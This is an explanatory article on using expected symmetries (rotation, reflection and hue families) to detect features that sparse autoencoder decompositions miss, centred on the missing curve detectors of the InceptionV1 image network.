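# Using expected symmetries to detect what an interpretability decomposition has missed

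## Features, feature inventories and symmetry

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to explain what it computes. Much of their work is splitting the network's internal activity into features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "a curve opening to the left" in an image or "the name of a country" in a sentence. A feature inventory is the list of features that a method produces for a network or one of its layers. Researchers rarely know what an inventory leaves out, because they have no independent list to compare it with.

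Symmetry can suggest some of the features that an inventory has missed. Suppose an inventory contains detectors for edges with the light side at the top, left and right. The network probably also detects edges with the light side at the bottom, so an inventory without that detector is probably incomplete.

### Neurons and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number for a given input, so a layer with n neurons turns the input into a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Interpretability would be fairly easy if every neuron stood for one feature. Some do, such as the neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that respond to curves at particular angles. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and in large language models neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be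 rare.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

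The pentagon's directions are not at right angles, so when one feature is active, its neighbours seem faintly active too. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Large networks also have room for many features with little interference. An n-dimensional space holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

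On this picture the activity x of a layer is a sum of feature directions f, each multiplied by the strength a with which the feature is present:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Most of the strengths are zero for any one input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", for which the activity might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". None of these directions has to correspond to a single neuron, so a list of neurons would miss them. This picture remains a hypothesis about real networks, and the word "feature" itself has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and advise against committing to any of them early.

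### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes in the activity of one layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design, which has two parts. The encoder computes a strength z for each of the SAE's units, called latents. It takes a weighted sum of the layer's activity, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

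zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activity. Each latent has a direction d, and the full set of directions is the dictionary:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions so as to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second penalizes latent activity, which pushes the SAE to use few latents for each input. This form assumes that every direction d has length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening every d. The number λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each input.

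Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, about 65% of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers described their inventory of features as incomplete.

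Older papers, including this one, call the SAE's units "features". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the concept it may capture. This distinction is useful because the loss doesn't compare the SAE's latents with the features of the network under study. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), therefore treats recovering a network's true structure as a separate goal from reconstruction and sparsity.

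### What "incomplete" can mean

The simplest case is a feature with no counterpart in the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found such cases in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by "stitching" SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already covered the same information, which was then duplicated. Others improved it, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. The latents that helped tended to have a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0).

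A feature can also disappear by merging with another. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would cover them, but a blue square would then need two active latents, "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can give each of the nine combinations its own latent and use only one at a time. The sparsity term rewards this, but the dictionary then has no latent for "blue". Leask and colleagues found something similar in a real SAE, where a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

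Finally, the dictionary may miss part of the layer's activity, which then remains in the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error, x − x̂, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the original activity predicted about half of the error vector, far more than it would if the error were unstructured noise. This suggests that SAEs mostly fail to learn large regions of the activity space. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same passages as smaller ones. Some of the error probably consists of features that a larger dictionary would capture. But in the middle layers, the part that the linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, and it may not correspond to missing dictionary entries.

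### Why low reconstruction error does not settle the matter

Reconstruction error alone cannot test whether a dictionary is complete. The nine coloured shapes are an example, since that dictionary can rebuild every input perfectly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a general algebraic reason. If the decoder's sum is written as a matrix product Dz, then for any invertible matrix B, the dictionary DB with strengths B⁻¹z gives the same result, because (DB)(B⁻¹z) = Dz. Reconstruction alone therefore cannot single out one dictionary. Sparsity rules out many of the alternatives but generally leaves some ambiguity.

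Choosing the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error can mean choosing the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only five latents per input. It blended features that tend to occur together and reached an error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true features, with the same limit, had an error of 4.88. They also proved that the correct dictionary never minimises the expected error when an SAE can use fewer latents than there are active features.

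Rare features are especially easy to miss. Omitting a feature that occurs with probability p and strength a adds at most roughly p·a² to the average squared error, which is little when p is small. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common features occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, almost all of them from the most frequent. Better reconstruction does not reliably prevent missed features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) ran 200 SAE fits on artificial data whose features systematically occurred together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect,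 but no run recovered the full dictionary. The median cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.5–0.7, below the 0.95 threshold for recovery.

These experiments show that an SAE can score well and still have a very poor feature inventory. Because they used artificial data, they cannot measure how much an SAE misses in a real language model, where nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem on real activity from language models, where SAEs with some parts held at or near random starting values scored 0.87 on a standard interpretability test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

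### Groups, orbits and equivariance

A better test needs some outside knowledge of what the inventory should contain, which symmetry can supply. A group is a set of transformations in which performing any two in succession gives a transformation that is also in the set, and every transformation has an inverse in the set (Cohen and Welling, 2016, *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*). The rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For example, a turn of 90 degrees followed by one of 270 is the same as no turn. The orbit of a thing is the set of results from applying each transformation in the group to it. An image with a light upper half and a dark lower half has an orbit of four images, with the light half at the top, left, bottom and right.

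Now let f be the function that turns an image x into a layer's activity, and g one of the rotations. The layer is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x)

for every image and every rotation. On the left, one rotates the image and then runs the network. On the right, one runs the network first and then transforms the activity. The letter g stands for a different operation on each side, since rotating an image moves pixels while "rotating" the activity moves responses from one unit to another.

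Suppose an inventory has four edge detectors, one for each position of the light half of an image. With their responses listed in the order top, left, bottom, right, an image with light at the top gives (1, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the image 90 degrees anticlockwise moves the light half to the left and gives (0, 1, 0, 0). Shifting the first list one place to the right gives the same result, as the equation requires. The last column of the table shows the responses from an inventory that lacks the "bottom" detector.

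| Light half of the image | All four detectors | Without the "bottom" detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Left | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Right | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Three of the four rotated images produce a response and one produces none. The silence marks a gap, a predicted member of the family that the inventory does not contain. (A feature family is a set of features that are transformed copies of one another.)

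Invariance is the special case in which transforming the input leaves the activity unchanged, so that f(gx) = f(x). The sum of the four responses is invariant because it equals 1 for each image in the orbit. If a unit computed this sum, there would be no rotated partners to look for. The four edge detectors are equivariant only as a set. Cohen and Welling observe the same in ordinary image networks. If such a network learns rotated copies of one filter, their outputs are equivariant together but not individually.

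The expected number of features in an orbit is the size of the group divided by the number of its transformations that leave the feature unchanged. For example, a detector for a thin vertical line responds in the same way after a half turn, so its orbit under the four rotations has two members, and searching for four would produce two false gaps.

### The check as an argument

Put formally, the check has two premises and a conclusion:

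1. The network represents every member of a certain family.
2. The inventory lacks one of the members.
3. Therefore the inventory is incomplete.

An argument from expected symmetry can identify which feature a decomposition has missed, whereas a reconstruction score cannot. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it must doubt at least one of them. However, finding every member of an expected family is little evidence about whether the decomposition has missed features that belong to no predictable family.

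The first premise fails if the network never learned the expected feature, in which case the inventory correctly omits it. Most networks have no built-in rule that forces them to treat all rotations alike, so training may not produce every member of a family. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found many families of rotated features in InceptionV1, but they caution that the copies may not match exactly and that some families have "holes". However, the network may still represent a feature that has no neuron of its own. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same network and found latents for several curve angles that no known neuron covered.

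The second premise fails if the member is in the inventory in a form that the search did not recognise. A latent for "Canada" might also encode the "country" property, leaving the "country" latent inactive on that word. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent. Continuous families, such as angles or days of the week, raise a harder version of the problem, because networks often arrange their values along a manifold, a curved low-dimensional shape such as a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that a small group of an SAE's latents can jointly reproduce the whole circle, with none of them standing for a particular value, or each latent can cover one stretch of it. The SAEs they examined tended towards a muddled mixture of the two. A search for one latent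 per value could therefore report gaps in a family that the dictionary represents well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues instead search for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another.

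## Rotated, mirrored and recoloured features in an image network

Searching for missing family members makes sense only if networks form families. Much of the evidence that they do comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each neuron applies one small pattern of weights at every position in the image, so a detector for a vertical line works equally well anywhere in it. The design has no such rule for rotation, reflection or colour, so training usually has to produce another neuron to detect the line at another angle.

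Olah and colleagues found at least some families of features that are transformed copies of each other in every network trained on natural images that they studied. They think the vast majority of features in the early layers belong to families that vary by rotation, hue, size or a combination of these. But their article is a catalogue of chosen examples, with no count of how many neurons belong to a family.

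### Rotated families and their expected size

Rotated copies are most common in the early layers. One layer has ten curve detectors, each for a different angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoother texture on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found fifteen of these in one layer about a third of the way through the network. Edge detectors, line detectors and detectors for hatched textures also come in families of rotated copies.

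The rule for orbits gives the expected size of each family. A curve has to turn 360 degrees before it looks the same again, a line 180 and a hatched texture 90. At the same angular spacing, a family of line detectors therefore needs half as many members as a family of curve detectors. The table applies the rule to 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees.

| Stimulus | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Expected members |
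|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1 (no turn) | 16 |
| Boundary between fine and coarse texture | 1 (no turn) | 16 |
| Line | 2 | 8 |
| Hatched texture | 4 | 4 |
| Circle | 16 | 1 |

Reflection adds members to some feature families but not to others. The mirror image of a simple curve is the same curve at another angle, so a full set of rotated curve detectors already covers it. But the mirror image of an S-shape is a backwards S, which no rotation can produce. An S-shape looks the same after a half turn, so the 16 rotations give 8 distinct members, and including reflections brings the family to 16.

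Symmetry determines the range of angles that a family should cover, but not the spacing between its members. It therefore doesn't explain why InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in one layer and fifteen high-low frequency detectors in another. Since there is no correct total to compare against, a missing member is detectable only as a range of angles to which no neuron responds.

The number of rotated copies to expect depends on the symmetry of the neuron's response, which can differ from the symmetry of the picture. In the layer after the high-low frequency detectors, Schubert and colleagues found boundary detectors that respond in roughly the same way whichever side has the fine detail. Rotating the picture by 180 degrees swaps the two sides but leaves the response roughly unchanged. Someone who counted from the picture alone would expect twice as many of these detectors and wrongly report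 that some were missing.

### Hue, and hue combined with rotation

Hue is a position on the colour wheel, so it can rotate through 360 degrees. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to one hue in the centre of a patch and the opposite hue around it. Olah and colleagues found these colour centre-surround units for different hues as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Rotating the image does not change their responses, so the size of the family depends only on the number of hues.

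Colour contrast units, which are very common in the early layers, respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. They vary in both hue and angle, and the two interact. Take a unit that responds to green on the left and purple on the right. Turning both hues halfway round the colour wheel puts purple on the left and green on the right, and so does rotating the image by half a turn. In symbols,

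(hue + 180°, angle) = (hue, angle + 180°)

Doing both restores the original stimulus. The 16 angles and 8 hues give 128 combinations, but each stimulus appears twice, so the family has 64 members. Counting all 128 combinations as distinct would produce 64 false gaps.

An orderly response to hue does not by itself show that a network has learned hue features. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) turned the hue of rendered shapes through a full circle and recorded the activity of trained vision networks. The activity followed a fairly simple loop, with 84–88% of its variation in components that repeat once or twice per turn. But an untrained network was even more regular than a trained one (0.976 against 0.868 on the same measure), so much of the pattern comes from the images and the network's architecture. Evidence for a learned hue family has to come from the individual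 units and their weights.

### Testing whether units belong to one family

Two neurons may look like copies of each other and still respond differently. To test whether a group of neurons are rotated copies, researchers take an image that strongly activates one of them, rotate it and record how all of them respond. If they are copies, the first neuron's response falls as the image turns and the next neuron's rises. Plotting each neuron's response against the angle gives its tuning curve. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) obtained a bell-shaped tuning curve for each of their neurons, centred on that neuron's preferred angle.

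To test the high-low frequency detectors, Schubert and colleagues drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the angle of the boundary, and also varied the ratio between the two frequencies to check whether a neuron's preferred angle depended on a particular texture. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

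This takes a lot of manual work. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, automated it. A convolutional neuron produces a map of responses, one for each position in the image. Write f(x)ᵢ for the map of neuron i on image x, and g for a rotation. The score of neuron i is

max over j of similarity( f(gx)ᵢ , g f(x)ⱼ )

The score compares neuron i's map on the rotated image with a rotated copy of every neuron's map on the original image, and takes the best match. A high score means that neuron i has a partner j, which may be neuron i itself. A separate invariance score measures how much each neuron's own map stays the same when the image is rotated.

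In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Bruintjes and colleagues found that the partner score was much higher than the invariance score in the early and middle layers. The network had mostly learned rotated copies of features in separate neurons, with few neurons that ignore rotation. Adding rotated digits to the training data made little difference except in the last layers, so early families may form even when the task doesn't require them. The scores fell with depth. Among larger networks trained on ImageNet, four convolutional networks scored higher in their intermediate layers than a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. Predictions based on InceptionV1 may therefore be less reliable for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers.

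The method only works for quarter turns, because the rotated grid of responses has to line up with the original, so it would miss a gap at 40 degrees. Bruintjes and colleagues also averaged the scores over whole layers, which hides individual gaps, although a low score for one neuron could indicate a missing partner.

### How the weights rotate

The weights provide separate evidence that the members of a family are copies. High-low frequency detectors have a simple circuit, which is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Such a detector could get its preferred angle either by combining inputs that already prefer an angle or by spatially arranging inputs that have no preferred angle.

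Schubert and colleagues settled this by examining the weights from the preceding layers. Most of one detector's strong inputs fell into two clusters. Neurons in one cluster excited the detector from the left and inhibited it from the right, and those in the other did the opposite. The same two clusters fed the other detectors in the family, in different spatial arrangements. One cluster seemed to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

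To check this, the researchers used matrix factorisation, which summarises a large table of weights as a few shared patterns, and found two weighted combinations of neurons. They then showed the network images of a single texture at various frequencies and angles. One combination responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and both mostly ignored the angle. A high-low frequency detector therefore adds up evidence of fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, and rotating this arrangement of weights gives the next member of the family.

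Olah and colleagues describe the general pattern with an equation. If T is a transformation such as a rotation, and W(a → b) is the weight from feature a to feature b, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(Ta → Tb)

The weight between two features depends only on how they relate to each other. In the high-low circuit, the inputs have no angle, so T changes only the detector and the spatial layout of its weights. When small curve detectors feed larger ones, both sets of detectors rotate. Small curve detectors excite large ones at the same angle and inhibit those at the opposite angle. Hue works similarly between two layers of centre-surround units. Units excite those with the same hue, tend to inhibit those with a slightly different hue, and have weights near zero to those with a very different hue.

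A circuit can also combine units at many angles into one that has no preferred angle. Green-purple contrast units, for example, combine into a centre-surround unit through the same pattern of weights as in the high-low circuit, but with inputs and outputs swapped. The researchers chose some of these examples because their weights were unusually clean, so other units in the same families may follow the equation less closely.

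Schubert and colleagues also found the high-low family in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, at between 29% and 33% of each network's depth. Each network's detectors covered the full circle, but their preferred angles varied somewhat between networks. We can therefore use one network's family to estimate what range another should cover, but not the exact angles.

### Mirrored pairs

In the middle layers of InceptionV1, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right pairs become common. Olah and colleagues give three examples: detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, for S-curves and their mirror images, and for a human to the left or right of an animal. This makes sense for a network trained on photographs, in which dogs face left about as often as right but are rarely upside down.

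*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) follows one such pair through a circuit of four layers. The circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways have matching units in three layers and inhibit each other at every step, which sharpens the contrast between them. Their outputs then combine in units that respond to a head facing either way. The weights are also mirrored. For example, in units for a head with a neck, the head counts only if it is on the correct side.

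The network could have ignored direction in a simpler way, by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Finding a unit that ignores direction is therefore not enough evidence to predict a mirrored pair in an earlier layer.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, looked for mirrored pairs more systematically. They trained a small image network with a penalty for giving different outputs to an image and its mirror image. The first layer had 64 filters, which are the patterns of weights that neurons apply. Each filter was either nearly symmetric or had a mirrored twin. As symmetry predicts, families had one member if mirroring left the filter nearly unchanged and two otherwise. In a network trained on randomly mirrored images without the penalty, the twins matched less exactly.

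They also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet. They mirrored all the filters of a ResNet50, reordered its neurons to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If every neuron had an exact mirror-image counterpart, averaging would not reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points with two standard training recipes, compared with about 20 points in earlier work that merged two separately trained networks. Ordinary image networks are thus close to mirror-symmetric as a whole, but not exactly. Networks trained without labels lost more accuracy.

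Whether a network treats left and right alike depends partly on its task. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the same photographs of house numbers, half of them mirrored, and varied only the labels. The network trained to classify a mirrored 7 as a 7 came to respond similarly to left and right views of faces and other symmetric objects, while the one trained to treat mirrored digits as separate categories hardly did so.

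The same researchers found that left-right symmetry in AlexNet grew from layer to layer and was stronger than symmetry under vertical flips or quarter turns. But their measure compares each neuron only with itself, so neurons score highly when they respond to both an image and its mirror image. A pair of left and right snout detectors would score poorly. The result helps explain why left-right reflection is special in image networks, but it doesn't show how common mirrored pairs are.

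### A network with forced rotations

Olah and colleagues also predicted that if the rotated families were real, and not something the researchers had read into the pictures, similar ones should appear in a different network. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons came in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation.

Many did. In one layer, the researchers found counterparts of several large families from InceptionV1:

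- curve detectors
- boundary detectors, which combine several cues to find the edges of objects
- divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out
- oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur parting in a particular way

They concluded that this was a successful and far from trivial prediction, and a useful check for researchers who rely on qualitative judgement. The result is better evidence for the types of feature than for the completeness of each family, because the design guaranteed all 16 copies. The experiment therefore could not show whether ordinary training would have produced every one.

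The model's accuracy was "abysmal", which the researchers attributed to making no effort to tune it. That weakens the comparison somewhat, since a poor classifier may learn different features from a good one. Later work suggests that the symmetry did not cause the low accuracy. *Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) cites a 2023 comparison in which rotation-invariant networks typically outperformed ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, though they took far longer to train. The paper's own networks, which have left-right symmetry built in, matched or beat ordinary ones on ImageNet at larger sizes with about half the computation.

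### Holes and near-copies

Olah and colleagues describe some families of neurons as having "holes", where a transformed version of a neuron is missing. For instance, the ten curve detectors cover some angles poorly, although the network may still represent those angles without a dedicated neuron.

For some families, researchers can't predict the full set of members. Olah and colleagues mention dog heads with short and long snouts, human and dog versions of the same feature, and units that differ in camera perspective. These resemble rotated copies, but they don't come from a group of transformations. Repeated rotation passes through every member before returning to the starting point, but researchers have no similar way to work out how many snout lengths to expect, or whether a feature with human and dog versions should also have a cat version.

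Even when a family is complete, one unit's connections may differ slightly from the pattern. Schubert and colleagues found such an irregularity among the inputs to the high-low frequency detectors. The weights of one input neuron matched those of the neurons that simply respond to fine texture. That neuron already responds to a contrast between textures, so we might have expected it to excite a detector along the boundary instead.

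Finally, researchers have to find the families before they can use them to predict anything. Olah and colleagues did this by going through neurons and grouping them by hand.

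## How the missing curve detectors were found

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are the clearest case of researchers seeing a gap in a feature family that a better decomposition later filled. Cammarata and colleagues described the first inventory, a list of ten neurons, in 2020. Four years later, Gorton trained the SAE that filled the gap.

### The ten curve neurons

The neurons are in a layer called mixed3b. According to Olah and colleagues, they respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and respond slightly more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

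Photographs are a poor way to map such a neuron, because they don't come labelled with the angle and radius of every curve, and clean curves are rare in them. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew their own. They varied the angle and radius of a simple curve in small steps and recorded each neuron's response to every drawing. For one neuron, this gives a heat map with angle along one side and radius along the other. The neuron responds to a wide range of radii but only a limited range of angles. The range of angles is wider for tightly bent curves, since a tight curve contains more directions. (A straight line has only one direction, while a circle has all of them.)

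The researchers measured each neuron's response in standard deviations of its activity on ordinary images. The best drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above average, so the neurons react far more strongly to a plain drawn curve than to a typical patch of a photograph.

Cammarata and colleagues compared the whole family using a radial tuning curve, which plots the angle of the stimulus around a circle and the strength of the response as the distance from the centre. Each neuron appears as a petal pointing towards its preferred angle, so a family that covers every angle has petals all the way round. The ten neurons in mixed3b leave two large gaps at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom.

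Olah and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the curve detectors together cover the full 360 degrees. Both descriptions can be right because the neurons' tuning curves are bell-shaped. A curve whose orientation falls in a gap may still weakly activate the neurons on either side, even though none responds strongly. Whether the family is complete depends on how strong a response must be to count as coverage.

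There was good reason to expect detectors at the remaining angles, since photographs contain curves at every angle and the network's method of detecting them would work at any angle. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out that method from the weights and used it to build artificial curve neurons by hand. These responded much like the real ones across a range of radii and angles.

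### A worked example of a gap

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from InceptionV1. Suppose a family has ten detectors, 36 degrees apart. Each gives a response of 1 to a curve at its preferred angle, and its response to a curve δ degrees away is

r(δ) = exp(−δ² / (2 × 20²))

The 20 is the tuning width in degrees, so the response falls to about half at 24 degrees from the preferred angle. The ten responses add up to between 1.39 and 1.40 at every angle, so the complete family covers the circle almost uniformly. Removing one detector has the following effect.

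| Distance of the curve from the removed detector's angle | Sum with ten detectors | Sum with nine | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.40 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 18° | 1.39 | 0.72 | 52% |
| 36° | 1.40 | 1.20 | 86% |
| 54° | 1.39 | 1.36 | 98% |
| 72° | 1.40 | 1.40 | 100% |

The summed response never reaches zero, because the two neighbours each contribute 0.2 in the middle of the gap. So a gap can be real even when some neuron responds at every angle.

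The depth of the dip depends on the tuning width. If the width were 40 degrees, removing a detector would lower the sum from 2.79 to 1.79, a loss of only 36%. If it were 10 degrees, even the complete family's sum would drop to 0.40 halfway between neighbours, the same as in the middle of the gap in the table. A weak response at one angle is therefore not enough to identify a missing detector. Narrow tuning produces ten equal dips, one every 36 degrees, whereas a missing detector produces a single dip that breaks the pattern. Real families are less evenly spaced than this one, which makes the pattern harder to judge.

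### Gorton's sparse autoencoder

Gorton first made sure the network was the one Cammarata and colleagues had studied. Small errors in a normalisation step significantly changed the behaviour of the PyTorch version of InceptionV1, so Gorton corrected them.

The layer mixed3b splits into parallel branches that process patches of different sizes. Earlier research had found that the curve detectors were concentrated in the branch with 5 × 5 filters. Gorton trained the SAE on this branch alone to save computation. The SAE had eight latents for every neuron in the branch (an expansion factor of eight).

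Gorton recorded the branch's activity at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those on a plain background, produce little activity, so Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the strength of their activity. Gorton then trained the SAE on the shuffled records for about 500 passes, or 5 billion activity vectors counting repeats.

The oversampling was meant to save computation, but it probably also helped the SAE find uncommon curves. SAEs tend to omit rare features, and sampling strong activity more often makes any feature that occurs with it more common in the training data.

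Gorton then repeated the test with synthetic curves, this time on both the neurons and the SAE's latents. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that no curve neuron covered, filling several of the gaps in the radial tuning curves.

The plots express responses in standard deviations, as the earlier ones did. This is reliable for comparing preferred angles but less reliable for comparing strengths. A unit that is active on 10% of inputs, always with strength 1, has a standard deviation of 0.3, so its response is 3.3 standard deviations. If it were active on only 1% of inputs, the same response would be about 10 standard deviations. Latents tend to be active less often than neurons, so their petals may look longer for this reason alone.

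The study does not establish how many curve detectors were missing. It was a very early report, presented at a machine learning conference workshop. Gorton believed its examples were representative but did not defend this systematically, and the plots show only a subset of the new curve latents. Gorton later referred to "many additional curve detectors" in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), which introduces a method that builds rotation into the decomposition. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues studied the same neurons again and judged that SAE latents fill most of the gaps, which suggests that some remain.

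Even so, the result is a success for the symmetry argument. Nothing in the SAE's training referred to rotation or to the angles that the neurons lacked, yet latents appeared where the symmetry predicted them. The list of neurons was incomplete, and the network did represent at least some of the missing angles. Gorton studied which images activate the new latents, but not whether later layers of the network use these directions. Testing that would require changing the activity along them and measuring the effect.

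### The double curve neuron

The layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which Cammarata and colleagues did not count among the ten curve detectors. Each responds to curves at two very different angles, and the researchers suggested that these neurons partly cover some of the missing angles. A double curve neuron can't distinguish its two curves by itself, but its activity combined with that of other neurons can. Gorton suspected that the missing curve detectors were in superposition.

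The test case was neuron 359, which responds to two curves. Of the three latents with the strongest weights to it, one detected the first curve, another detected the second, and the third responded to both, much like the neuron. The third might be a real feature, since some shapes contain both curves, or the SAE might have failed to separate them.

To find out, Gorton trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties and looked for the corresponding latents in each. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve latent fell, while those of the two single curve latents rose. This supports the view that the double curve latent was a failure of the SAE.

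The penalty's arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose the two curves have directions of length one, at right angles to each other. If both curves are present at full strength, two separate latents have a total strength of 2, while a single latent that points midway between them needs only √2, or about 1.41. A higher penalty would therefore favour the double curve latent if the two curves often appeared together. If they usually appear apart, using the double curve latent raises the total strength. For example, the SAE might build one curve from a shared part of length 0.6 and a remainder of length 0.8, for a total of 1.4, when a single latent could represent the whole curve with a strength of 1. A higher penalty discourages this, so the double curve latent should shrink, as it did.

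This result comes from only one neuron, and the double curve latent became weaker but may not have disappeared. A higher penalty also does not always give a truer decomposition, as the coloured shapes example showed.

Gorton's SAE also split a neuron in an earlier layer that researchers had been unable to classify. The resulting latents respond to several kinds of pattern, including changes of brightness at various angles. This suggests that neurons without a clear meaning can contain members of other rotated families.

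### Separate detectors or one continuous curve

Fel and colleagues think the search for missing curve detectors rests on a misleading picture of the network. They trained a decomposition in which each unit is a block of directions, rather than a single direction as in an SAE, and the directions in a block can be active together in any proportion. With blocks of 16 directions, a single block responded to curves at every angle, so the decomposition didn't need a separate unit for each angle.

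As a synthetic curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the layer's activity traced a closed loop. Any such loop can be written as a sum of harmonics around a fixed centre:

m(θ) = u₁ cos θ + v₁ sin θ + u₂ cos 2θ + v₂ sin 2θ + …

Here θ is the angle of the curve, and each u and v is a fixed direction. The first harmonic repeats once per turn, the second twice, and so on. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variation. Fel and colleagues conclude that the network has one continuous curve manifold, and that the many separate latents are an artefact of the SAE.

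On this view, there is no correct number of curve detectors. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a feature of this kind as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Any list of single directions can only sample this manifold, and a "missing" curve detector is a stretch of it with too few samples.

However, the harmonics alone do not rule out a family of separate detectors. As a curve rotates, the responses of the ten detectors in the worked example also trace a closed loop, with 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of the variation in the first four harmonics. Fel and colleagues measured 44%, 26%, 17% and 7% in the network's raw response to the curves. The match is partly luck, because the tuning width of 20 degrees was chosen only for illustration, but it shows that a ring of bell-shaped detectors can produce harmonics like these. Fel and colleagues ran a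 control that ruled out random noise as the source of the higher harmonics, but it did not test whether separate detectors could be the source.

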